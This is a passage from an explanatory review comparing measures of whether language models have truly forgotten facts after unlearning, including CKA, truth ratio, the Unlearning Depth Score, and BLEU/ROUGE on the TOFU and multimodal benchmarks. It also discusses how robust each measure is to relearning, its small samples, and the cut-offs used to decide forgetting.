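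Truth ratio shows why faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a measure. It separated the 60 models almost perfectly, but many unlearned models whose truth ratio indicated forgetting regained their preference for the true answer much faster than the retain model acquired one. An unlearning method can make a model indifferent between a true answer and a false one without removing the fact.

### Reading internal states does not guarantee a good measure

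Centred kernel alignment (CKA) had the worst overall score of the 20 measures that Lee and colleagues tested, although it uses the model's internal states directly. It checks whether texts with similar internal states in one model also have similar states in another. Lee and colleagues used it to measure how far unlearning had moved a model towards the retain model.

CKA compares the overall arrangement of the states, and a fact about one author may be a tiny part of that arrangement. Unlearning can rearrange the states without removing the fact. One pass of relearning also shifts them, which is why CKA scored 0.013 on that test. The measure may also magnify noise, because it divides by the difference between the states of the full model and the retain model. The two models share nine tenths of their TOFU training, so that difference is probably very small.

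Another internal measure uses Fisher information to estimate how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. The measure's faithfulness was 0.712, slightly below ROUGE's. Lee and colleagues explain that sensitivity reflects how training went rather than what the model knows. Quantization also changes this sensitivity a lot because it rounds the weights.

The logit lens and the Unlearning Depth Score did much better, probably because both measure how well a model's states support one particular answer. The logit lens was badly wrong on the "historical fiction" example, where unlearning had distorted the states. Its faithfulness of 0.927 does not show that such errors are rare, because the models in that test had not been through unlearning. Its relearning score of 0.812, against 0.900 for patching, is more relevant.

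These measures also have an advantage over ROUGE, because they use a retain model as a reference. Ten of the 30 models without the facts had the same training data as that retain model, and ten of the 30 with the facts had the same data as the full model. The Unlearning Depth Score should almost automatically be near 1 for the first ten and near 0 for the second. But the reference can't be the only reason it did well, since CKA used the same reference. Giving Min-K% a retain model to compare with lowered its faithfulness from 0.907 to 0.891.

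### A test that puts BLEU first

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result for models that take both images and text. They tested 13 measures on LLaVA 1.5 (seven billion parameters), using a benchmark of questions about people in pictures. BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, had the highest overall score at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921 and truth ratio at 0.896. The paper did not rank extraction strength, exact memorisation or any measure of internal states.

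BLEU and ROUGE-L had good faithfulness in Chen and colleagues' test, at 0.910 and 0.870, which counts in their favour. But the test was easier for them because Chen and colleagues reworded only the questions for models whose equivalents Dorna and colleagues had trained on reworded answers. A model that learned the facts from the original answers would tend to reproduce the reference's wording, and overlap scores work best when it does. Another set of models learned longer versions of the answers, but these could still contain much of the original wording. Chen and colleagues warn that overlap scores may depend on how closely the two answers match in wording.

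The quantization formula from Chen and colleagues also favours scores that start low. It uses the same kind of ratio as the original formula from Dorna and colleagues, but applies it to a score that is high when a model has forgotten. If BLEU doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 after quantization, the original formula gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, which looks like serious instability. If the forgetting score is one minus BLEU, the newer formula gives 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which looks like almost no instability.

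There may also have been little for relearning to recover. Before any unlearning, the model trained on the target facts had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 on the forget set, and the retain model had 0.207. They got 13.5 and 12.5 per cent of fill-in-the-blank questions right. If an unlearned model never knew much more than the retain model, the two will relearn at similar speeds, and almost any score will look robust. The trained model had learned something about the correct answers, if only their wording, because it gave them about twice as much probability (0.50 against 0.25), a difference that barely showed up in ROUGE-L.

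The overall ranking again lets high robustness make up for low faithfulness. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy had a faithfulness of only 0.626, not far above chance, but a robustness of 0.986 lifted its overall score to 0.766. The study shows that ROUGE can separate models fairly well when their answers keep the reference's wording, but it is weak evidence that ROUGE can be trusted after unlearning has changed that wording.

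### How far do these rankings carry?

Both text studies rank measures using a model with one billion parameters and a single benchmark of invented authors, TOFU. The image-and-text study uses a larger model but also only one benchmark. In all three, the researchers added the target facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from a model's main training are harder to remove. A measure that works on TOFU could therefore do worse on facts that appeared thousands of times in the web text used to train a commercial model.

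The samples are also small. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.06 if the models were independent. The actual error is probably larger, because the models come in sets of ten that share the same training text. Extraction strength's lead over ROUGE is probably real, since both studies found a gap of more than 0.1 on the same kind of test. The Unlearning Depth Score's lead over truth ratio in faithfulness, 0.971 against 0.947, is too small to rank one above the other with confidence.

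Lee and colleagues designed the Unlearning Depth Score and also revised the test in which it ranked first. They published the formulas and the results for every measure, which makes the comparison easier to check, but a test by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing. Similarly, Pratyush Maini led the work on TOFU and its truth ratio and also worked on the first study.

Another problem with relearning on the forget set is that it gives the model the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that tests which add a lot of new information may re-teach the knowledge they are meant to detect, and recommend adding as little as possible. The comparison with the retain model addresses much of this problem, though unlearning may also change how quickly a model learns.

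Even with a good measure, deciding whether a particular model has forgotten requires a cut-off. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 for the Unlearning Depth Score, the value that best separated their two groups. This is fairly lenient. In their check on partly trained models, the score roughly matched the share of the forget set that a model had never seen, so a model that had learned a fifth of the facts (80 of the 400 answers on TOFU) would score about 0.8 and pass. Even so, when they used other measures to pick the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, only two of the eight exceeded 0.77.

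A cut-off also has to account for models that forget too much. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures into a forgetting score on which higher means less knowledge. The retain model scored only 0.31, while GradDiff scored 0.97. GradDiff ranked first of eight methods on forgetting and general usefulness, but last once the ranking also included membership inference, which compares each model with the retain model.
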